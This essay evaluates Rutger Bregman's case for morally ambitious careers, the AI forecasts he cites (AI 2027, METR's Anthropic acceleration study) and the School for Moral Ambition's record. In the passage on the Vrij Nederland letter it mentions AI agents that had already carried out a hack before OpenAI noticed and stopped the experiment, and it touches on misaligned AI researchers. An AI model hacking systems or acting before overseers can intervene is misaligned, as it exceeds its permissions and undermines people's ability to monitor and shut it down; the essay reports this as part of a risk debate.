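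Luu's count is strong evidence against relying on Zitron but only weak evidence against sceptics in general. Many of the quoted predictions rest on a single belief, that the industry would soon run out of growth or money, so they are hardly independent mistakes. They are also more about companies than about the dangers of the technology. The blogger Nick Heer, whom Tsai also quotes, thinks Zitron is a poor choice of sceptic because others are more qualified and accurate.

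In 2022, Luu had also reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong. This is a problem for Bregman's comparison, because bold forecasters as a group have a poor record, and he chose his examples after seeing which of them had been right.

Bregman cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots. Kokotajlo later led work on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Bregman retells the ending in which AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030. *AI 2027* also has a more hopeful ending in which development slows down. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added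 that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Bregman says the world is running five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. That figure comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and refers only to how much AI speeds up AI research. The world is behind the scenario by the forecasters' own broader grading. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found most of the scenario's qualitative predictions on schedule, but its quantitative measures advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The forecasters raised that estimate to 75 percent in July.

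The acceleration also surprised them. Less than three months earlier, its probability was below 4 percent in even their most aggressive model. They now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of it arriving before 2029. When forecasters underestimate a danger, people have more reason to worry, but the forecasters have not been "proven right".

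### What METR found at Anthropic

Lifland and colleagues took their estimate from an investigation of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Bregman also cites the investigation directly. He writes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that roughly 80 percent of the speedup comes from the AI itself.

Both numbers come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They put the models' scores on a common scale and compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate over the preceding nineteen months. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with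 a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

The first number is fairly well supported but depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speedup may be smaller for work without them. Bregman presents the 80 percent as a conclusion, although METR offered it as an uncertain guess. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

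METR is confident, however, that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the trend over the next year. Bregman also cites Anthropic's own figures, according to which AI led 1 percent of the company's AI research tasks in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. His claim that AI now contributes substantially to its own development is well supported.

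How dangerous that makes AI is a separate matter. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When Bregman compares track records, he moves too easily from capabilities to catastrophe. People who correctly predicted how capable AI would become deserve to be heard on whether it will kill us, but nobody has a track record on that question.

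### Replies from sceptics and from supporters of a pause

The sceptics with the strongest case accept that AI is powerful but dispute what follows from that. Recht (2026), in *The Reverent in the Right*, distinguishes forecasting from diagnosis. He argues that a critic who explains how the AI industry concentrates power is describing a cause, which a list of correct predictions does not refute. He still recommends essays he collected in 2019, years before ChatGPT, because they deal with the people who build AI and the myths they believe. Bregman's essay on the intelligence curse is also a diagnosis of this kind. Critics who said that machines would never reason cannot use this defence, because they were making a forecast.

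Others doubt that AI will lead to human extinction. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, thinks AI is causing many growing problems, none of which involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill other people.

A group of Dutch academics and journalists gave a more technical reason in a letter to the magazine Vrij Nederland, aimed at the technology commentator Alexander Klöpping. They complained that nobody can find the basis for the 10 percent chance of extinction he had mentioned on television. They added that AI agents always depend on ordinary infrastructure, such as network connections, which people can monitor and shut off. In the incident Klöpping described, OpenAI did stop the experiment once it discovered what was happening. But shutting agents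 off helps only if somebody notices in time, and these agents had already carried out a hack.

The forecasters whose record persuaded Bregman are among those who favour a pause. Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI, ideally across the whole industry and then under an international agreement. They believe companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human aims, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, insists that the AI race is a choice, because governments could stop the companies or the companies could stop themselves.

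Supporters of a pause want an international agreement because a ban in one place moves the work elsewhere, so Bregman's objection about California, Texas and Abu Dhabi does not answer them. He even identifies a means of enforcing such an agreement. He points out that the Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and that democratic countries together control several such chokepoints. If this is "real power", as he writes, it could support a pause as well as a European building programme. A better objection would be that the United States and China might not agree, or might cheat, but the treaties he proposes face the same difficulty.

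Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, makes a different criticism. He reports that the video version of Bregman's November essay ends by asking people to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety organisations and talk to others. Foster finds this absurdly mild if the end of the world is near, and wonders why anyone who believed it was would not turn to force. But drastic action is not necessarily effective, and Bregman has always judged campaigners by results. Bregman's real difficulty is that the forecasts he now trusts leave about a year, while the British society against the slave trade, his favourite example of a small group that changed history, was founded in 1787 and did not win abolition of the trade until 1807.

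### What his reversal does to the talent argument

Bregman later said he had misjudged people who were doing what he asks of others. They had picked a potentially enormous problem and put up with looking foolish. Few people worked on it, which counted in their favour on neglectedness, one of his three tests for choosing a cause. He misjudged its scale because he did not believe the problem existed.

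Bregman did not risk this mistake with lead poisoning, since doctors can measure lead in a child's blood. The size of a future danger is a matter of judgement, and respectable opinion is a poor guide to neglected problems because a problem that everyone takes seriously soon attracts people to work on it. This is a reason to be slower to call a stranger's work wasted when the verdict depends on a forecast, though not to trust every unpopular cause, since most ideas that experts laugh at deserve it. Bregman's criticism of consultants is less open to this mistake because it compares their work with known ways of saving lives.

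The reversal also doesn't establish that the researchers' careers did much good. At most, it shows that they chose a real problem. Their impact depends on whether AI is safer because of them, and Lifland and colleagues' warning about misalignment suggests that the central problem remains unsolved. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, is harsher, arguing in *The AGI Mythology* that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

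This charge matters most for people who work on safety inside AI companies, and Bregman's remarks about such companies are mixed. At Stanford he treated much of Silicon Valley's work as harmful. A few months later he wanted democracies to build AI faster, which would make some engineering jobs at a European AI company good uses of talent. He also praised Anthropic's "moment of conscience" in limiting its model Mythos to a small group of cyber-defenders because of what the model could do to power grids and water systems. But he added that "conscience is not a policy".

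The best argument for taking a safety job at such a company is that someone inside has to have that conscience. The Swiss labour-market experiment described earlier supports this argument, because refusing an immoral job there only passed it to another person, and those who accepted could reduce the harm. The argument is weaker for an engineer who makes the models more capable, unless the employer is clearly more careful than its rivals. It is also weaker for safety staff if their presence mainly reassures customers and regulators.

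People with first-hand knowledge of AI companies disagree about whether to work at them. Franzen reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but he continued to work there. Judging which of them chose better by Bregman's tests requires an estimate of what each could change from inside. Bregman's call for talented people to work in government offers a way around the dilemma, because a public inspector can influence a company without helping it compete. A state institute could also have the legal power to refuse redactions like those METR's staff had to accept from Anthropic.

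If the forecasts are right, there may also be too little time to train for a career in AI safety. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. A student who began a three-year degree in autumn 2026 would graduate in 2029, perhaps too late to spend any of the 80,000 hours of their career on making AI safe. If Bregman believes these forecasts, the people he most needs are experienced engineers, lawyers and officials who can change jobs now, though he had written off many of them as too old in 2022.

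## What have critics said, and has the campaign moved anyone?

Most of Bregman's critics share his goals. Even Vladimir Snurenco of the Acton Institute, an American think tank that defends free markets from a religious standpoint, calls them noble. Critics object more to how he wants to achieve them, and on this the left and the right accuse him of opposite mistakes.

### Too little politics or too much

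The socialist magazine Jacobin calls Bregman "suspicious of systemic change" and dismisses his appeal to personal morality as "a shallow exercise in self-help". The worry is that a consultant who resigns does not change the laws and taxes that make consulting pay so well.

Snurenco, who has lived under Soviet socialism, thinks Bregman has far too much faith in the state. In *Rutger Bregman’s Vision*, published in Religion & Liberty Online, he describes Bregman as a collectivist who would remake society through taxes, legislation and huge charitable projects. He quotes Bregman's outburst at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Taxes, taxes, taxes!"

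Snurenco's description fits what Bregman does better than Jacobin's. The School for Moral Ambition's *Follow our fellows* lists eleven people who were working on "global tax fairness" in late 2026. One of them, Jean Díaz, spent more than a decade with multinational businesses and now helps developing countries negotiate international tax rules. Other fellows track food legislation in all fifty American states or argue for stricter tobacco laws in Brussels. Bregman asks individuals to change jobs, but the new jobs are largely about changing laws. Ainsworth (2024), in *How do we get talented people out of a ‘bullshit job’*, reports Bregman's view that taxation is the most important source of money for social causes. Bregman added that philanthropy still matters, because individuals rather than governments paid for the campaign against slavery.

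A socialist might answer that a few dozen professional advocates cannot take power from the rich without a mass movement behind them. Bregman would probably agree. Fryer (2025), in *Book of the day*, notes that Bregman's book presents Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat in 1955, as a cog in a highly organised movement. But the School mostly asks its members to think about their own careers, which is different from building such a movement.

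### Too ambitious and not ambitious enough

*‘Moral Ambition’ Is Too Ambitious, and Not Ambitious Enough*, a review in Oxford Political Review, accepts that many talented people waste their abilities and credits Bregman with showing very effectively that individuals can make a difference. It calls the book too ambitious because Bregman assumes that his readers already put the greater good above their own interests. According to the review, he never explains why other people's suffering matters so much, so he has nothing to offer someone who rejects altruism or resents every tax. The review also accuses him of believing, perhaps unconsciously, that good things always reinforce each other, when people who try to improve the world face hard choices, such as whether to cooperate with a dictator.

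Bregman thinks people take corporate jobs more for status than for money, and he told Ainsworth that he wants to make doing good fashionable with "20% shame, 80% enthusiasm". That gives readers who don't care much about altruism a motive to do good, though it doesn't show that altruism is right.

The complaint about trade-offs is only partly fair. According to Fryer, the book attacks "the illusion of synergy", the belief that all good causes go together. But Bregman's point is that a campaign with too many goals achieves none of them, which doesn't help when two values conflict. The School met such a conflict when Steven Baylis, a lawyer and one of its first fellows, wrote a report on how the EU could introduce a generational ban on tobacco sales, which would stop shops from ever selling to people born after a certain date. The ban could save many lives, but it would also take a choice away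 from adults. Bregman's three tests for choosing a problem can't settle how to weigh the lives saved against the lost choice.

The same reviewer thinks the book is not ambitious enough, because it aims only at a minimal standard of living for everyone and has no picture of a good life beyond that. The reviewer also argues that the book neglects government and democracy, and that Bregman confuses the claim that individuals have power with the claim that "the only power is individual".

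The reviewer goes too far in saying that none of the book's stories focuses on institutional action. Thomas Clarkson wanted an act of Parliament, and Ralph Nader's group helped to shape federal laws. But both put pressure on governments from outside. The School has the same bias towards working outside government, since its fellows work for charities, think tanks, trade associations and international bodies, but none works for a national government. Bregman's recent call for AI experts to join governments is a welcome exception.

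A book about careers doesn't need a full theory of the good life while hundreds of millions of people lack things that any such theory would include. The omission matters more when Bregman judges people who live differently.

### Ordinary lives and local work

Regina Munch asks in Commonweal whether Matthieu Ricard, the monk Bregman dismisses, was a good friend and neighbour, and what Bregman would say about people who live quietly and care for their families. She thinks the book leaves no room for Thérèse of Lisieux's advice to "do small things with great love". Fryer suspects Bregman would not be impressed by a few shifts in a hospice shop either. Snurenco retells a story from the writer Tim Carney, who began to feel like a participant in his church rather than a spectator when a friend asked him to stay behind and fold the tables. Snurenco fears that by calling anxious people's contributions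 meaningless, Bregman deprives them of such sources of dignity.

Bregman has two replies in the book. He says he is addressing people with education, time and money, and admits that others may not be free to follow him. He also tells readers to use the book to judge themselves, not to attack others, though he breaks this rule himself in his verdict on Ricard.

Bregman gives a better answer to the charge of elitism in his essay on garbagemen. He thinks refuse collectors should earn more than bankers, so he would presumably agree with Snurenco's praise for the janitor who cleans a school so that children can learn. He criticises privileged people in well-paid jobs. His argument is elitist mainly in that he places his hope in a small number of very able people.

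Counterfactual impact also gives more weight to some local work than the critics suggest. The hospital could replace Lucia Coulter, but if a daughter stops visiting her elderly father, perhaps nobody else will. The daughter's visits do a small amount of good, but almost all of it depends on her. Bregman's tests would still rank those visits far below a malaria campaign, but most people don't have to choose between the two unless a cause takes up all their time.

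Snurenco also argues that local projects work better, using malaria as his example. Bregman admires Rob Mather, a British businessman who organised sponsored swims and then set up the Against Malaria Foundation. Fryer says it has raised almost $750 million and distributed 340 million mosquito nets. Snurenco objects that this is a measure of nets rather than lives. He says malaria deaths fell from about 985,000 in 2000 to around 550,000 in 2024 for many reasons, including economic growth. He prefers a scheme in Malawi in which local nurses sold nets cheaply and taught their patients to use them.

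He is right that the number of nets is a poor measure of success. But if Mather's foundation deserves credit for one percent of the fall in deaths, it saves more than 4,000 lives a year. The Malawian scheme also belonged to Population Services International, a large global organisation, so it supports the case for employing local people rather than for staying small.

Snurenco also thinks that bankers can do good by behaving virtuously at work, as Michael Pakaluk argues in *Be Good Bankers*. An honest banker is better than a dishonest one, but Bregman asks what else the honest banker could have done. The School isn't hostile to business, either. It held a conference for more than 200 business leaders who had pledged to give up to 100% of their profits to effective charities, and it planned to turn the initiative into an independent organisation in 2026.

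### How much can Bregman ask of people?

In its review of *Moral Ambition*, Publishers Weekly found it unclear how the average person could change their life as much as Bregman suggests. Clarkson's example adds to the doubt, because he worked so hard that he had a mental breakdown at 33. Bregman acknowledges the danger of overwork in his epilogue and makes room for rest, friends and ice cream.

Munch agrees with Bregman that ice cream is permissible but asks why. If the reason is that rested campaigners achieve more, ice cream is only a means to more work. Bregman seems to mean that enjoyment is valuable in itself, in which case Ricard's serenity must have some value too. Bregman also doesn't say where the duty to help ends. His 10 percent pledge sets a limit for money, but he has no equivalent for careers.

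In practice, the School for Moral Ambition asks for less than the book does. It pays its fellows, though often less than they earned before. Johanneke Tummers, a former consultant, gave up about half her salary, which left her with what she called an ordinary Dutch income. The School's *Two Years Ago, We Started a Movement. Here's Our Impact So Far* (2025) admits that pressure to "go all in" can overwhelm people, and says the School now recommends smaller steps as well.

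Munch also worries about how moral ambition affects a person's character. She is uneasy that Clarkson won support by talking about dead sailors when he cared most about enslaved people, because this reminds her of how politicians manipulate opinion. But Clarkson told the public the truth. About a fifth of the crew died on each voyage, according to the book, and a campaigner may honestly use a good reason that isn't their main one. Her objection would be much stronger if he had invented or exaggerated the deaths.

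### History and economics in the Reith Lectures

In *Moral and Historical Confusion at the BBC*, the historian Goldman praises Bregman's lecture on the campaign against slavery but attacks the next one, on the Fabian Society. Bregman presented the Fabians, British socialists who formed their society in 1884, as a model of how a small group can change a country. He said that the eight-hour day, votes for women and public education had been "utterly fringe" ideas. Goldman points out that elementary education was already compulsory after 1880 and that members of Parliament had tried to give women the vote in 1867. He also says, mistakenly, that engineers on Tyneside won the eight-hour day in 1871; their strike was for a nine-hour day.

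These dates matter mainly to the lecture. They suggest the Fabians made less of a difference, because other people were already working for the same reforms. Bregman's case about careers doesn't depend on the Fabians.

Goldman's other, more serious criticism concerns the Fabians' politics. Leading Fabians, including Sidney and Beatrice Webb, supported eugenics, and in 1935 the Webbs published an admiring book about Stalin's Soviet Union. Goldman also considers the society undemocratic, because it wanted to reform people through the state whether they agreed or not. The Webbs were driven and idealistic, so they fit Bregman's definition of moral ambition rather well. Able people who devote their careers to a cause can do more harm than if they had stayed in a dull job, and Bregman's three tests offer little protection against a mistaken idea of what is good. The Oxford reviewer's demand for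 more argument about values therefore matters in practice.

The British accountant and tax campaigner Richard Murphy enjoyed the first lecture, but complained on his blog Tax Research UK of "a massive economic hole in the middle of the arguments". He doesn't say what should have filled it. For the talent argument, the most important omission would be an explanation of why finance and consulting can pay so much. If high pay draws graduates in, as the economic research on the allocation of talent suggests, then a lecture about moral decay leaves out part of the cause. AB magazine quotes one economic claim from the lectures, that solving poverty costs far less than "managing and policing it", but this is about public spending and doesn't explain career choices. Bregman comes closer in the essay on garbagemen, where he wants taxes to make useful work pay. (The BBC's decision to cut a line about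 Donald Trump from the lectures has no bearing on any of this.)

### The School as a test

Bregman and four co-founders launched the School for Moral Ambition in 2024, alongside the Dutch edition of the book. The School put up billboards in the Dutch financial district reading, "If you're so talented, why do you work here?" Bregman donates all his royalties from the book, and Ainsworth mentions a small group of other funders. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder with close ties to effective altruism, recommended a grant of €400,000 over two years for the School's work on food, according to Longterm Wiki's *The School for Moral Ambition*.

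The main programme is a fellowship for experienced professionals. According to The School for Moral Ambition's *Meet the Inaugural Cohort of the Moral Ambition Fellowships*, 653 people applied for the first round and 22 got a place. Twelve worked on moving Europe from meat towards plant-based and other proteins, and ten worked on tobacco control. After a month of training, they spent six months with a host organisation. The School's impact report gives these figures:

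| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Members of the School's community | over 20,000 |
| Participants in "Circles", small groups that discuss their next career step | over 1,400 |
| Fellowship applications over two years | 1,403 |
| Fellows in the first cohort | 22 |
| First-cohort fellows still active in their new field | 16 |

The report also advertises more than 2,800 sign-ups for "career-changing programs", apparently the sum of the fellowship applications and the Circle participants. Signing up takes little effort and shows only interest. The School itself expected more immediate career switches than it got.

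The 16 fellows are better evidence, since nearly three quarters of the first cohort stayed in their new field. But the fellowships ended in spring 2025, and The School for Moral Ambition's *our impact* (2025) covers the period up to 31 October, so most of those who stayed had done so for only about half a year. The fellows had also answered an advertisement offering to pay them to quit their jobs, and some might have left anyway. The School could find out by asking applicants who narrowly missed a place what they did next. No outside evaluator appears to have checked its results.

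Only some of the fellows came from the jobs that Bregman criticises. Katrien Martens had spent a decade in strategy consulting at Accenture, and Eline Goethals left advertising, where she had once helped to sell tobacco. But Gauri van Gulik had worked in human rights for two decades and had run Amnesty International's European office. Later rounds included Laura Graen, who had more than twenty years' experience in tobacco control, and David Mitchell, a tax expert hosted by a think tank where he is already a senior fellow. The School may well help such people to do more, but their earlier careers were not wasted.

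The results are harder to judge than the career changes. Joachim Verheyen left a corporate job in Antwerp and soon testified before Moldova's parliament, which then passed stricter tobacco laws. The School says he contributed to the laws, but Moldova was already debating them when he arrived. Erin Roman became director of Smoke Free Partnership, an influential position in European tobacco control. Martens and another fellow, Marin Vandamme, built a coalition that grew into a new organisation, The Protein Project. Many other fellows produced reports, events and policy proposals whose effect on health is still unknown.

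Host organisations rated the fellows 9.4 out of 10 on average. This suggests that professionals from other fields can quickly become useful to a charity, although the hosts had good reason to be generous about staff the School was supporting.

The School's experience also casts some doubt on Bregman's claim that what the world lacks most is talented people. The School reports that civil society organisations are under increasing pressure, which makes it harder for fellows to continue after the programme. The School for Moral Ambition's *Fellowship Summit 2026* (2026) mentions fellows who "exposed billion-dollar funding gaps in tobacco control". One of them, Elizabeth Molloy, studied why the field is so short of money even though it has strong evidence and experienced advocates, and tobacco kills 700,000 Europeans a year. If charities cannot afford to hire the people who want to join them,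 a banker may help more by donating than by resigning.

### Students and AI

The School for Moral Ambition has since turned to students. Its *U.S. University Fellowships* offers third-year students a $15,000 stipend and a ten-week summer placement. Bregman (2026), in *If you've lost faith in this generation, watch this five-minute video*, says that 8 percent of all Harvard juniors applied to the first cohort. The School counted 121 applicants for twelve places, which would be 8 percent of a class of about 1,500. Harvard's classes are slightly larger, so the true share is probably nearer 7 percent.

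That is a lot of interest in a new programme, but applying for a paid summer is a much smaller commitment than turning down a career in banking. The timing is clever, because banks and consultancies recruit many of their graduates through internships in the same summer. Still, well over 300 people in a Harvard class, between a fifth and a quarter, go into finance or consulting. Even if all twelve fellows would otherwise have joined them, the programme would have redirected only 3 or 4 percent. The School is now adding Princeton, Brown, Vanderbilt and Stanford, with twelve places each. The first Harvard fellows should graduate in 2027, and their first jobs will be better evidence of the programme's effect than the number of applicants is.

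Two of the students went to Pure Earth, which works on lead and other toxic pollution. One went to Vita Coco, a coconut water company, and another to an organisation called AI Plan.

Bregman lists AI safety among the causes open to students, but none of the School's four programmes for professionals is about AI. They cover tax, tobacco, European food policy and American food policy. The School chose the current fellows before November 2026, when Bregman told his readers to panic, so later rounds may be different. For now, the School is moving some people with AI experience into other fields. Melissa Draudt led AI product teams for several years and now campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, and Hannah Highfill left AI research at Google to build a system that tracks food legislation.
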